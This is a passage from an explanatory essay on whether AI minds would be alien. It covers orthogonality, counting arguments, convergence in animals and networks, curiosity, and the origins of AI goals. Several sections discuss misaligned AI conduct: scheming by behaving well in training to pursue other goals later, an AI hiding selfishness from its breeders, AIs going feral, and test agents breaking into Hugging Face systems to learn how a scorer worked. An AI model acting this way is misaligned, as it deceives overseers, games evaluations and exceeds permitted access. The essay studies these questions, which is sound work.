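The map covers ways of thinking as well as wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made a more exact claim about wants alone, called the orthogonality thesis. It states that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is one pursued for its own sake. On this view, a highly intelligent AI could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other.

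The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers would add a much bigger exception. If moral truths exist, and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent AI might have to be good. Bostrom replies that it could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed for moral understanding, or have another desire strong enough to override it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) stresses that replies based on an overriding desire assume only that an AI *could be* programmed with stable and overwhelming goals. *The domain of orthogonality*, however, argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the possible combinations of intelligence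 and goals.

Even if Bostrom's thesis is right, it is only about what is possible. *The Superintelligent Will* explains in a footnote that the thesis claims only that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that anyone could easily build a superintelligence with a goal of their choosing. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower thesis about the physical world: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, and people capable of building a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. Such agents could still be possible but unlikely. The thesis refutes the claim that a clever AI is bound to be kind, but it doesn't support the claim that one is bound to be cruel, or even indifferent.

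Bostrom separately claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which bears on how likely each is. This is plausible if a programmer writes the goal by hand, because counting takes a few lines of code and nobody knows how to write down compassion. It is much less obvious for a trained network, because nobody writes its goal. He also thinks a faithful copy of a human brain might inherit the original person's motives, so he doesn't think the huge range of possible goals makes every real AI's goals unpredictable.

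### A strange mind that isn't hostile

*Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) describes a mind that is alien in a different way from sand-counters and paperclip-makers, examples so common that readers can easily equate "alien" with "dangerous". Shanahan complains that fiction's benevolent and psychopathic AIs are both stereotypes drawn from the values of modern Western society.

Shanahan's alternative is the last in a series of stages. Infants and many animals are "non-reflective", because they can't tell how things seem from how they are. People who can tell the difference but haven't thought through what it implies are "pre-reflective". Someone who thinks it through may start to wonder, as Descartes did, whether the whole world is an illusion and only their own thinking is certain. Shanahan calls this the "reflective" condition, and thinks that philosophers get stuck there, treating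 the self and the world as separate. A "post-reflective" mind has faced the same puzzles and given up the idea that the self is a separate thing, though it can still tell itself from others for practical purposes.

Shanahan thinks few people, if any, have lived like this, because human brains evolved to keep one body and its offspring alive. Software wouldn't have that history. He borrows an imaginary creature from the philosopher John Campbell that often splits in two, like an amoeba, and often merges with others. If it split and merged too often, it could never finish a thought, so Shanahan gives it calm periods in between. A society of such creatures could do science. They would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think". Questions about personal survival would mean little to them, and he sees no reason an AI of this kind would want to reproduce or improve itself.

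Shanahan says that he isn't making an empirical prediction, and his essay shouldn't be read as a promise of safety. A mind with no attachment to itself could still have a project that hurt people, and he accepts that powerful, destructive AIs might never reach the post-reflective stage. But his example does show that a stranger AI isn't necessarily a more hostile one, since a paperclip-maker that defends itself is more like us in its self-preservation than Shanahan's AI is.

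He also questions how much of Yudkowsky's map sophisticated minds could occupy. Perhaps only systems organised in certain ways, with a great many processes working in parallel and combining freely, can be creative in an open-ended way. If so, large regions of the map contain no sophisticated minds, and we can infer little from the distance between two points on it. This is also a conjecture, and it depends on convergence, the tendency of separate processes to reach similar solutions to similar problems.

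### Twenty features of a mind

A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, because there are millions of tickets and each has the same chance of winning. We can work out that probability by counting tickets only because the organisers made the draw fair. Hardly any of the possible ways to fill a page with letters are in English, yet a book from a London library probably will be, because people don't choose letters at random when they write.

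Suppose we describe a mind by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it gets bored and whether it holds grudges, and that one answer to each is the human one. Of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations, only one matches humans on every feature.

If a fair coin settles each of the twenty features, the chance that all of them match a human's is 1 in 1,048,576. If some shared influence, such as training on human data, instead sets each feature the human way with probability 0.9, the chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, which is roughly 127,000 times higher. An AI with eighteen or nineteen matching features would also seem fairly human, so the table includes near matches.

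| Chance that each feature is human | All 20 human | At least 18 human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 99.9% |

Every row has the same number of possible minds, and the human pattern is always one of them. The rows differ only in how a mind is drawn. Nobody has measured the figure in the left-hand column for any real AI, and the 0.9 is just an illustration.

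The calculation also assumes the features are independent, which they surely aren't. Fear of injury and fear of death, for example, probably both come from having a body. Suppose the twenty features were always either all human or all non-human, and were all human 90 per cent of the time. Each feature would still have a 0.9 chance of being human, but the chance of a complete match would be 90 per cent. Or suppose every mind had exactly two non-human features, picked at random. Each feature would again have a 0.9 chance of being human, but a complete match would never happen. So even if someone did measure how often each feature is human, they would also need to know how the features depend on one another.

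The features also don't matter equally. An AI that had nineteen of the twenty and lacked only concern for other people's pain would count as 95 per cent human. So would an AI that cared about people but never got bored. Anyone under the first AI's power would care much more about the one missing feature than about the nineteen it had.

The chance of a complete match also depends on how finely we choose to divide the features. If we split the twenty features into 200 finer ones and keep the probability of 0.9 for each, the chance falls to about 1 in 1.4 billion, even though the AI is no stranger than before.

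### The dispute over counting arguments

A counting argument has the form "there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X". The best-known dispute about such arguments concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a report that a schemer could score well in training with almost any goal, whereas an AI that isn't scheming would need fairly specific goals. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. He put more trust in a looser version of the argument, whose conclusion is only that the possibility deserves real weight.

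Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. They took a network that other researchers had trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to each sum has about 430 million digits. The network saw 992 sums in training, and almost every assignment that gets all 992 right gives nonsense for the other sums. In practice, such networks learn to add, although by counting this one should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else.

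A neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this. These "poisoned" networks scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing would get 50. An ordinary network with similar settings scored 98 per cent. Ordinary training had found a good solution even though a great many bad ones were available.

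Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The problem is that its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how they choose it. It is 1/3 if they join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. All three methods seem fair, and "at random" doesn't specify which to use.

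Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argued that a sensible count favours simple rules, because there are more ways to write them. Suppose a program has ten binary digits. A rule that needs only three of them leaves seven free, so 128 (2⁷) different programs carry it out, while a rule that needs all ten has only one program. Addition is far simpler than a table of millions of unrelated answers, so if we count programs instead of rules, we should expect networks to learn to add.

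Byrnes thinks the same weighting still gives cause for worry, since the simplest possible goal would be something pointless rather than helpfulness. He adds that good behaviour in training can't rule out a bad goal in an AI clever enough to scheme, because almost any goal would give such an AI a reason to behave well. But he concedes that counting possible goals provides negligible evidence unless there are other reasons to think such scheming is a real possibility. The two sides are then arguing about what training favours and what the AI can do, and their disagreement depends little on the number of possible goals.

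A commenter on the 2026 post argued more boldly that, of all the weight settings of a gigantic network that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishingly small share would produce a friendly one. The commenter concluded that making friendliness likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the way the weights are chosen. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares reasoning like the commenter's to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because hardly any of the possible sequences work. That count may be right, but evolution doesn't pick whole proteins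 at random.

The commenter has a point that a process needs specific information about humans to produce human-like minds. Pretraining can get that information from human writing, so a fair coin is a poor model of today's language models, though this doesn't tell us how human their reasoning or goals will be. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence for their view that AIs trained by methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, and the size of the space of possible minds can't provide that evidence.

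An AI that grew out of random self-copying programs would have no human writing to draw on, so anyone who expected it to think like us would need another reason, such as that it had faced the same problems as our ancestors. The range of possible minds is a good reason not to be confident that an undesigned AI would be like us, but it doesn't make an alien one probable. That depends on what the process that produced the AI tends to favour. Self-copying programs, for example, copy, compete and die out under particular rules, which favour some kinds of mind over others.

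## Do the same problems produce the same kind of intelligence?

Sharks and dolphins have much the same shape, although sharks are fish and dolphins descend from animals that walked on land. Both have smooth, tapering bodies because that shape moves through water well. If similar problems also produce similar minds, an AI that nobody modelled on people might still end up resembling them, because it had to solve the problems that their ancestors solved.

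### Minsky's aliens

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued for this kind of convergence in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He thought we could talk to extraterrestrials because they would think in ways similar to ours. The argument also applies to machines, since it assumes only a thinker with hard problems and limited resources. Minsky called his arguments "very weak", but he set out two principles clear enough to examine.

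He called one of them economics. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thought that managing them requires symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion, so an animal that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same one twice and couldn't learn from experience. An animal that can pick out a wolf from the scene can use what it learned about wolves in winter snow when it sees one in summer grass. Minsky expected intelligent aliens, for similar reasons, to break hard problems into easier ones and to plan before filling in the details.

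The other principle, sparseness, is that some ideas have no near neighbours. Anything that resembles them is either the same idea or something vastly more complicated. Minsky's example is arithmetic. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from each gives 0 = 6, and adding 3 gives 3 = 9, so a shepherd could no longer tell three sheep from nine. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and every multiplication table he drew up went wrong. His explanation is that a short set of rules can have an enormous number of consequences, but there are very few short sets of rules. If we change one consequence slightly, usually no short set of rules will produce the altered version.

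Minsky had also run an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, in which they worked through the first few thousand Turing machines, tiny programs in a format that Alan Turing described in 1936. Most of them stopped, erased their data or went round in circles. Every machine that did anything interesting lengthened a string of symbols one symbol at a time, which is a kind of counting. Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will find counting early and the alternatives to it much later.

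A search of a few thousand machines is shallow, though. In one common version of the format, there are 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. Machines as small as the ones Minsky looked at can do little besides count. The results of a search also depend on what it keeps. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let random programs interact, programs that copied themselves took over.

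Ordinary arithmetic also has at least one simple alternative. A clock face works like the altered numbers above, with 12 in place of 6, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Minsky says such systems are useless for keeping track of real things. He is right about objects such as sheep, but the clock system is useful for keeping track of hours. People use both systems and would recognise either in an alien, so this exception does little to weaken his larger point.

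But he expected sparseness to fail somewhere, because complicated things can vary in many ways, and he warned that introspection won't tell us where. For example, standing on two feet feels simple to us only because the brain machinery behind it is hidden, and some aliens might find it astonishing. He also said we could talk to aliens *provided* they wanted to cooperate. His principles are about ideas and don't cover what anyone wants.

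### Crows, apes and octopuses

Evolution has carried out something like Minsky's search several times. The last common ancestor of crows and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, and nothing suggests it was especially clever. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull grubs out of wood, much as chimpanzees strip stems to fish for termites. Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, often move their food if another bird saw them hide it. In experiments, both ravens and apes have saved a tool that they would need only later. The psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in 2004 that the two groups had separately evolved the same mental abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning ahead.

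Crows and apes evolved similar abilities with very different brains. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Apes rely heavily on the cortex, a sheet of cells in six layers. Birds have no six-layered sheet, and much of their forebrain consists of dense clusters of neurons. Some of the finer wiring does look alike, though, and both groups inherited neurons and a forebrain from their common ancestor.

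The octopus is a harder test because its ancestors and ours separated more than 500 million years ago, when both were probably something like worms. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms, which can do a good deal of sensing and grasping without detailed control from the brain. But octopuses learn mazes and open jars, and one species carries coconut shell halves across the sea floor to hide in later. Their eyes, like ours, have a lens that focuses light on a retina, but they evolved separately and have no blind spot.

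Memory, learning from consequences and flexible problem-solving recur in all three groups, then, but a layered cortex, a strongly centralised nervous system and social life don't. Crows and apes can live for decades, mostly in company, and spend a long time raising their young. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, the females usually at about the time their eggs hatch. An octopus therefore has no long-term mate to care about, as a crow may. These animals seem to have developed similar skills because they faced similar problems, but much of what they want differs where their problems differed.

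Three groups of animals are a small sample for a claim about every possible intelligence. All of them have bodies to feed and predators to avoid, which a program may not have. Researchers also tend to look for abilities they know how to recognise, such as using tools, so an animal clever in some other way might well fail every test.

### Measuring whether networks converge

A trained neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one treats as similar. They can't compare the lists number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the fifth number needn't mean the same thing in both.

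Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network placed closest to it and the ten other captions that the language network placed closest to its caption. The picture's score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. If a picture of a lighthouse has two such matches, it scores 0.2. The score for the two networks is the average over all the pictures. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance.

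The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two networks agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is sixteen times what chance would give but far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They were more struck by the trend. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. They suggested that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things, because pictures and sentences would both be shadows of the same world.

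Part of their explanation resembles Minsky's. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. A larger network is also more likely to contain the best solution. They add a proof for an idealised world, in which some networks learn to make the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* match the following quantity, apart from a constant:

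log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two occur close together. Suppose rain occurs in 10 per cent of moments, open umbrellas in 5 per cent, and both in 3 per cent. The fraction is 0.03/(0.10 × 0.05) = 6, and its natural logarithm is about 1.8. A film and a diary that recorded every shower and every umbrella would contain the same counts, so a network trained on the film would learn the same similarities as one trained on the diary. The proof requires each record to preserve everything about the events, which no real film or diary does. Even so, when the researchers worked out which colours tend to occur together in text and in images, both sets of results gave roughly the layout that people perceive, with similar shades close together.

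### What later tests found

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which bigger networks can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity measures go up as the lists of numbers get longer, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks have more chances of a close match by luck.

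To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions, so that the lighthouse might go with a caption about a bishop. They repeated the analysis on many shuffled sets and counted only the similarity above what these produced. On one common measure of how all the items are arranged, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the measure based on neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

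*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether vision and language networks agree about neighbours in much detail. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest match for a car may be another car because the collection contains nothing closer. Among millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pairing of a vision network with a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks fell much less. Longer captions helped, but hardly at all beyond 100 to 250 words. Agreement had also levelled off among recent language models, even as their scores on reasoning tests rose.

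The fall in the score is less dramatic than it looks. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures but less than a ten-thousandth of 1 per cent of 15 million, so the second test requires far finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent each time, the score stayed stable. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the dispute arises because the tests differ in strictness. They also found that correcting for chance matches can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they regard convergence of the whole arrangement as an open question. It seems safe to say that vision and language networks share broad categories, such as cars and birds, but that nobody has shown they organise the details within a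 category the same way.

Similar lists of numbers could also play no part in what the network does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes an objection of this kind, and its 2026 text supports it by arguing that we need to know how a representation works within the whole system. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) partly answers this objection. For each word, the study finds the change in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly turns one network's changes into another's, including for words not used in the fitting. This held between vision and language networks, which suggests that they share something about how they use their representations.

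None of this shows what an independent mind would converge on, because both kinds of network learned from people, who chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. If two networks both put dogs near cats, the pattern may come from nature or from our habit of keeping both as pets. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often want systems that think like humans and may be steering them that way, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A system that learned by acting on the world and observing the results would be a better test, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has looked for convergence in networks that predict the effects of actions.

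### What AlphaZero found in chess

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes closer to an independent learner. Its makers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, with rewards based on the results. It soon played better than any human. For each position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then follows those moves and the likely replies many steps ahead, and the network learns from what the search finds.

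Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that AlphaZero's network encoded many concepts that human chess players use. They tested for a concept, such as king safety, by checking whether a simple formula could estimate it from the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero was trained without any human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. They must have been useful for winning at chess, as Minsky's argument would lead us to expect. But this kind of test starts with a list of human concepts, so it can't find any others.

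Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study that the journal PNAS published in 2025, looked for the others. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one of them clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a list of numbers *v* that would separate the two:

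make the sum of the absolute values in *v* as small as possible, while keeping *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the network's representation of a position in the chosen line, and *z*⁻ is the same for the matching position in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The inequality means that *v* must score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Keeping the entries of *v* small leaves most of them at zero, so *v* captures a compact idea instead of describing the entire board. For plans that *avoid* something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

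Many of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested that version on new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between strong human players, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

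Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried more positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which positions, while AlphaZero lacks those habits and combines ideas more flexibly.

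The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. The first filter kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, so the study shows that humans can learn *some* of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, not that they can learn all or most of them. Some of the rejected concepts probably applied to just one position, but others may have been real knowledge that doesn't transfer easily.

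Chess is also unusually likely to show convergence. People invented the game, and AlphaZero's makers gave it the same pieces, rules and aim that human players have. An AI that arose among self-copying programs would share much less with us. Even in chess, AlphaZero and humans work in only partly similar ways. AlphaZero uses many of our chess concepts, but it examines tens of thousands of positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a handful.

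### Curiosity without enjoyment

Crows, apes and octopuses all investigate unfamiliar objects, and any intelligence that never did so would miss a great deal. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an undesigned AI would have to seek out useful information, but argue that it needn't share our pleasure in discovery or want novelty for its own sake.

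Their alternative is to calculate what an answer would be worth. Suppose a mining robot can dig at only one of two sites. The first will yield 10 tonnes of ore. The second has a 20 per cent chance of yielding 30 tonnes and otherwise yields nothing, which averages 6. Without more information, the robot should dig at the first site. If a survey could reveal what the second site holds, the robot would dig there only when the survey found ore, and at the first site otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 tonnes. The survey is therefore worth up to 4 tonnes of ore, so a robot that cares only about ore has a good reason to carry it out.

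One objection is that nobody can do this calculation for most discoveries. A curious person digs at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds buried treasure, but a calculating robot wouldn't know what figures to use. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could notice how often odd things turn out to matter and make a policy of investigating them. It might always look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, and check discoloured soil when that took little effort. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide anyway, since many people enjoy stories about Thor's lightning bolts but are bored by the physics of lightning.

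They treat boredom and pain in much the same way. An AI that wanted the tastiest possible cheesecake would have to try many recipes, but it could do this without ever getting bored with one.

| What a mind needs to do | How humans do it | Another way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find out useful things | Enjoy discovery | Estimate what an answer is worth |
| Avoid getting stuck in a routine | Get bored | Keep exploring until it no longer pays |
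| Stop repeating harmful actions | Feel pain and dread it | Lower the expected score of the action |

The middle column mixes feelings with motives, but a system can have a motive without any feeling. Engineers sometimes build something like a drive for novelty into reinforcement learning programs by giving them extra reward whenever they meet something they failed to predict. This can help a program explore a maze with a distant exit. It can also leave the program stuck in front of a virtual television that shows random static, because the program never learns to predict the next picture.

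Such programs suggest that a drive for novelty can replace a calculation too demanding for a limited mind, while needing far less computation. This makes it more plausible that training would produce such a drive, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They doubt these would look much like human curiosity, and suspect a very intelligent AI would replace them with something more efficient.

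Their own reasoning gives some reason to doubt that second claim. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It wouldn't give itself the ability to enjoy things, because it would judge the change by its present goal, and time spent on enjoyment would mean fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that already valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep that drive, because it would judge the loss by its present goals. The argument does show that an AI without our kind of curiosity would have no need to acquire it. Whether an AI started with something like curiosity would depend on how it came about.

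The shared function still helps predict such an AI, because almost any capable planner will investigate a strange noise. The motive matters more once exploring no longer helps the AI get what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine their cheesecake-lover with a billion galaxies to use. It might use up one of them over a million years without repeating a recipe, and during that time it would look like the most curious creature in the universe. Then it would settle on the best recipe it had found and make only that until the end of time.

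## Where would an undesigned AI get its goals?

A mining robot can work out that a survey is worth 4 tonnes of ore only if it already has the goal of getting ore. Its owner can write that goal into it. If nobody designed an AI, either the process that produced it also produced its goals, or it has none. Some well-informed people expect such an AI to be very capable but have no goals.

### No evolution, no instincts

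In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that intelligence helps an animal or machine reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which favoured ancestors that stayed alive and left offspring, and so built those aims into nervous systems as instincts. AI systems have no such ancestors and never needed a survival instinct, so Zador and LeCun concluded that these systems will serve whatever goals we set.

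Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They find some support for this in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

They are right that being clever doesn't make anything want to survive. But processes other than natural selection might also produce that want, and their argument doesn't rule this out. When they write of goals "we set", they also assume that people can directly set a trained network's goals.

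Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems undergo natural selection. He applied three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI models vary, companies keep the successful ones and drop the rest, and new models inherit features of old ones. Natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition between companies to produce selfish AIs.

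Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet all three conditions too. People killed the dogs that bit them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and over generations many breeds became gentle and obedient. The result depends on who controls reproduction, and people still control it for AI. GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Engineers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and replace whole designs at once, whereas most animals inherit small changes from one or two parents.

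Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated AI could be dangerous. An army could select AIs for killing, much as people bred fighting dogs. A clever AI might also work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help if something other than natural selection can make an AI selfish. They agree with him that blind selection could make AIs very dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

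In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI that evolves in this fuller sense may come soon. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines which AIs reproduce. They have also objected that people will be able to judge complicated AIs only by their outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but when breeders selected pugs for the flat faces they liked, they also gave the dogs breathing trouble.

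Boudry objects mainly to the word "goal". An evolved creature has drives that it can't set aside, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to keep itself alive. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context, and the program has no self. If nobody asks today's models anything, he writes, they will sit there "until the end of time".

Readers of his essay responded by pointing to an event from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. They got past a series of obstacles to do this, so they had a goal in the sense that a dog going round a wall has one. But the goal grew out of a task people had set and needed none of the lifelong drives Boudry has in mind, so it falls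 between his two kinds of goal.

### Can a chess program come to want something else?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that an AI with narrow goals can't develop broad ones by itself. By a desire they mean a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, with or without feelings. They call a desire "productive" if it can guide behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's hunger is productive, because hunger combined with the belief that there is lettuce nearby gives the rabbit a new desire to eat the lettuce. AlphaZero, in their description, desires only to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the broader desire to win chess matches, it would try to talk people into playing. Their argument goes like this:

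1. An agent that acts in many kinds of situation needs productive desires.
2. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. I can look out of the window to find out whether it is raining, but the view can't make me want rain unless I already want something that rain would help with.
3. An agent left to itself therefore gets new desires only from old ones, and these are no more productive than the desires they serve. From wanting to win, AlphaZero can come to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3. It can't go from wanting that move to wanting to win.
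4. So a specialised agent stays specialised, however good it gets at its speciality.

Jebari and Lundborg also describe a different accident, in which engineers build in a broad goal without noticing. Their example is a machine with the goal of producing pig iron but too little intelligence to pursue it far. As the machine improves, it learns that there is ore under people's houses. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but they leave that case for another time. They also grant that natural selection could widen an AI's desires without human help, though they expect this to happen slowly.

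*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* asks where an AI gets its first desire, since it has no earlier desire to derive it from. A network with random weights doesn't want anything. After training on the video game StarCraft, it wants to win the game because the training algorithm has changed its weights. A system can therefore gain a desire by reasoning from desires it already has or by being changed, and the argument from productive desires covers only reasoning.

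Jebari and Lundborg could say that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which their argument allows for. But then an AI could get a desire from outside without any person having chosen it. Their argument still works against the idea that a chess program with fixed weights could get so good at chess that it starts to want paperclips. It gives little reason to think that an AI still in training, or programs that keep rewriting one another, won't acquire new desires.

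### Programs that copy themselves

The random programs in *Computational Life* rewrote one another. The main experiment started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, such as moving a pointer along the string or copying a byte, and most of the rest did nothing. In each round the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program and cut it in half again, without scoring the results. Instructions and data shared memory, so a running program could overwrite itself and its partner.

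Suppose one string, *S*, happens to copy itself over whatever it is joined to. If we call its partner *F*, for food, then:

*S* + *F* → 2*S*

If the number of copies doubled every round, a single *S* would fill all 131,072 places in 17 rounds, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Real takeovers were less certain, because when *S* landed in the second half of a pair, its partner ran first and might wreck it. When the researchers planted one hand-written copier in a fresh soup, their name for the collection of strings, the copier took over in 22 per cent of runs.

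When nobody planted a self-copying program, such programs still took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely present from the start, since only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half the runs ended in a takeover. *Computational Life* concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

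Some of the same Google researchers have since changed their minds about part of this. The original study could detect copiers only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested each program by running it with random partners for five generations and checking whether its descendants still matched. The soup produced its first copier after about 5 million such tests. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million tests to find one. But when about half the bytes in the random strings were instructions, it took only 450,000, and making one more useful byte common reduced that to 94,000.

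So interaction isn't an especially good way to find a copier, though a copier needs it to spread. However, Knierim and colleagues gave the random search some help, because they knew which bytes would be useful.

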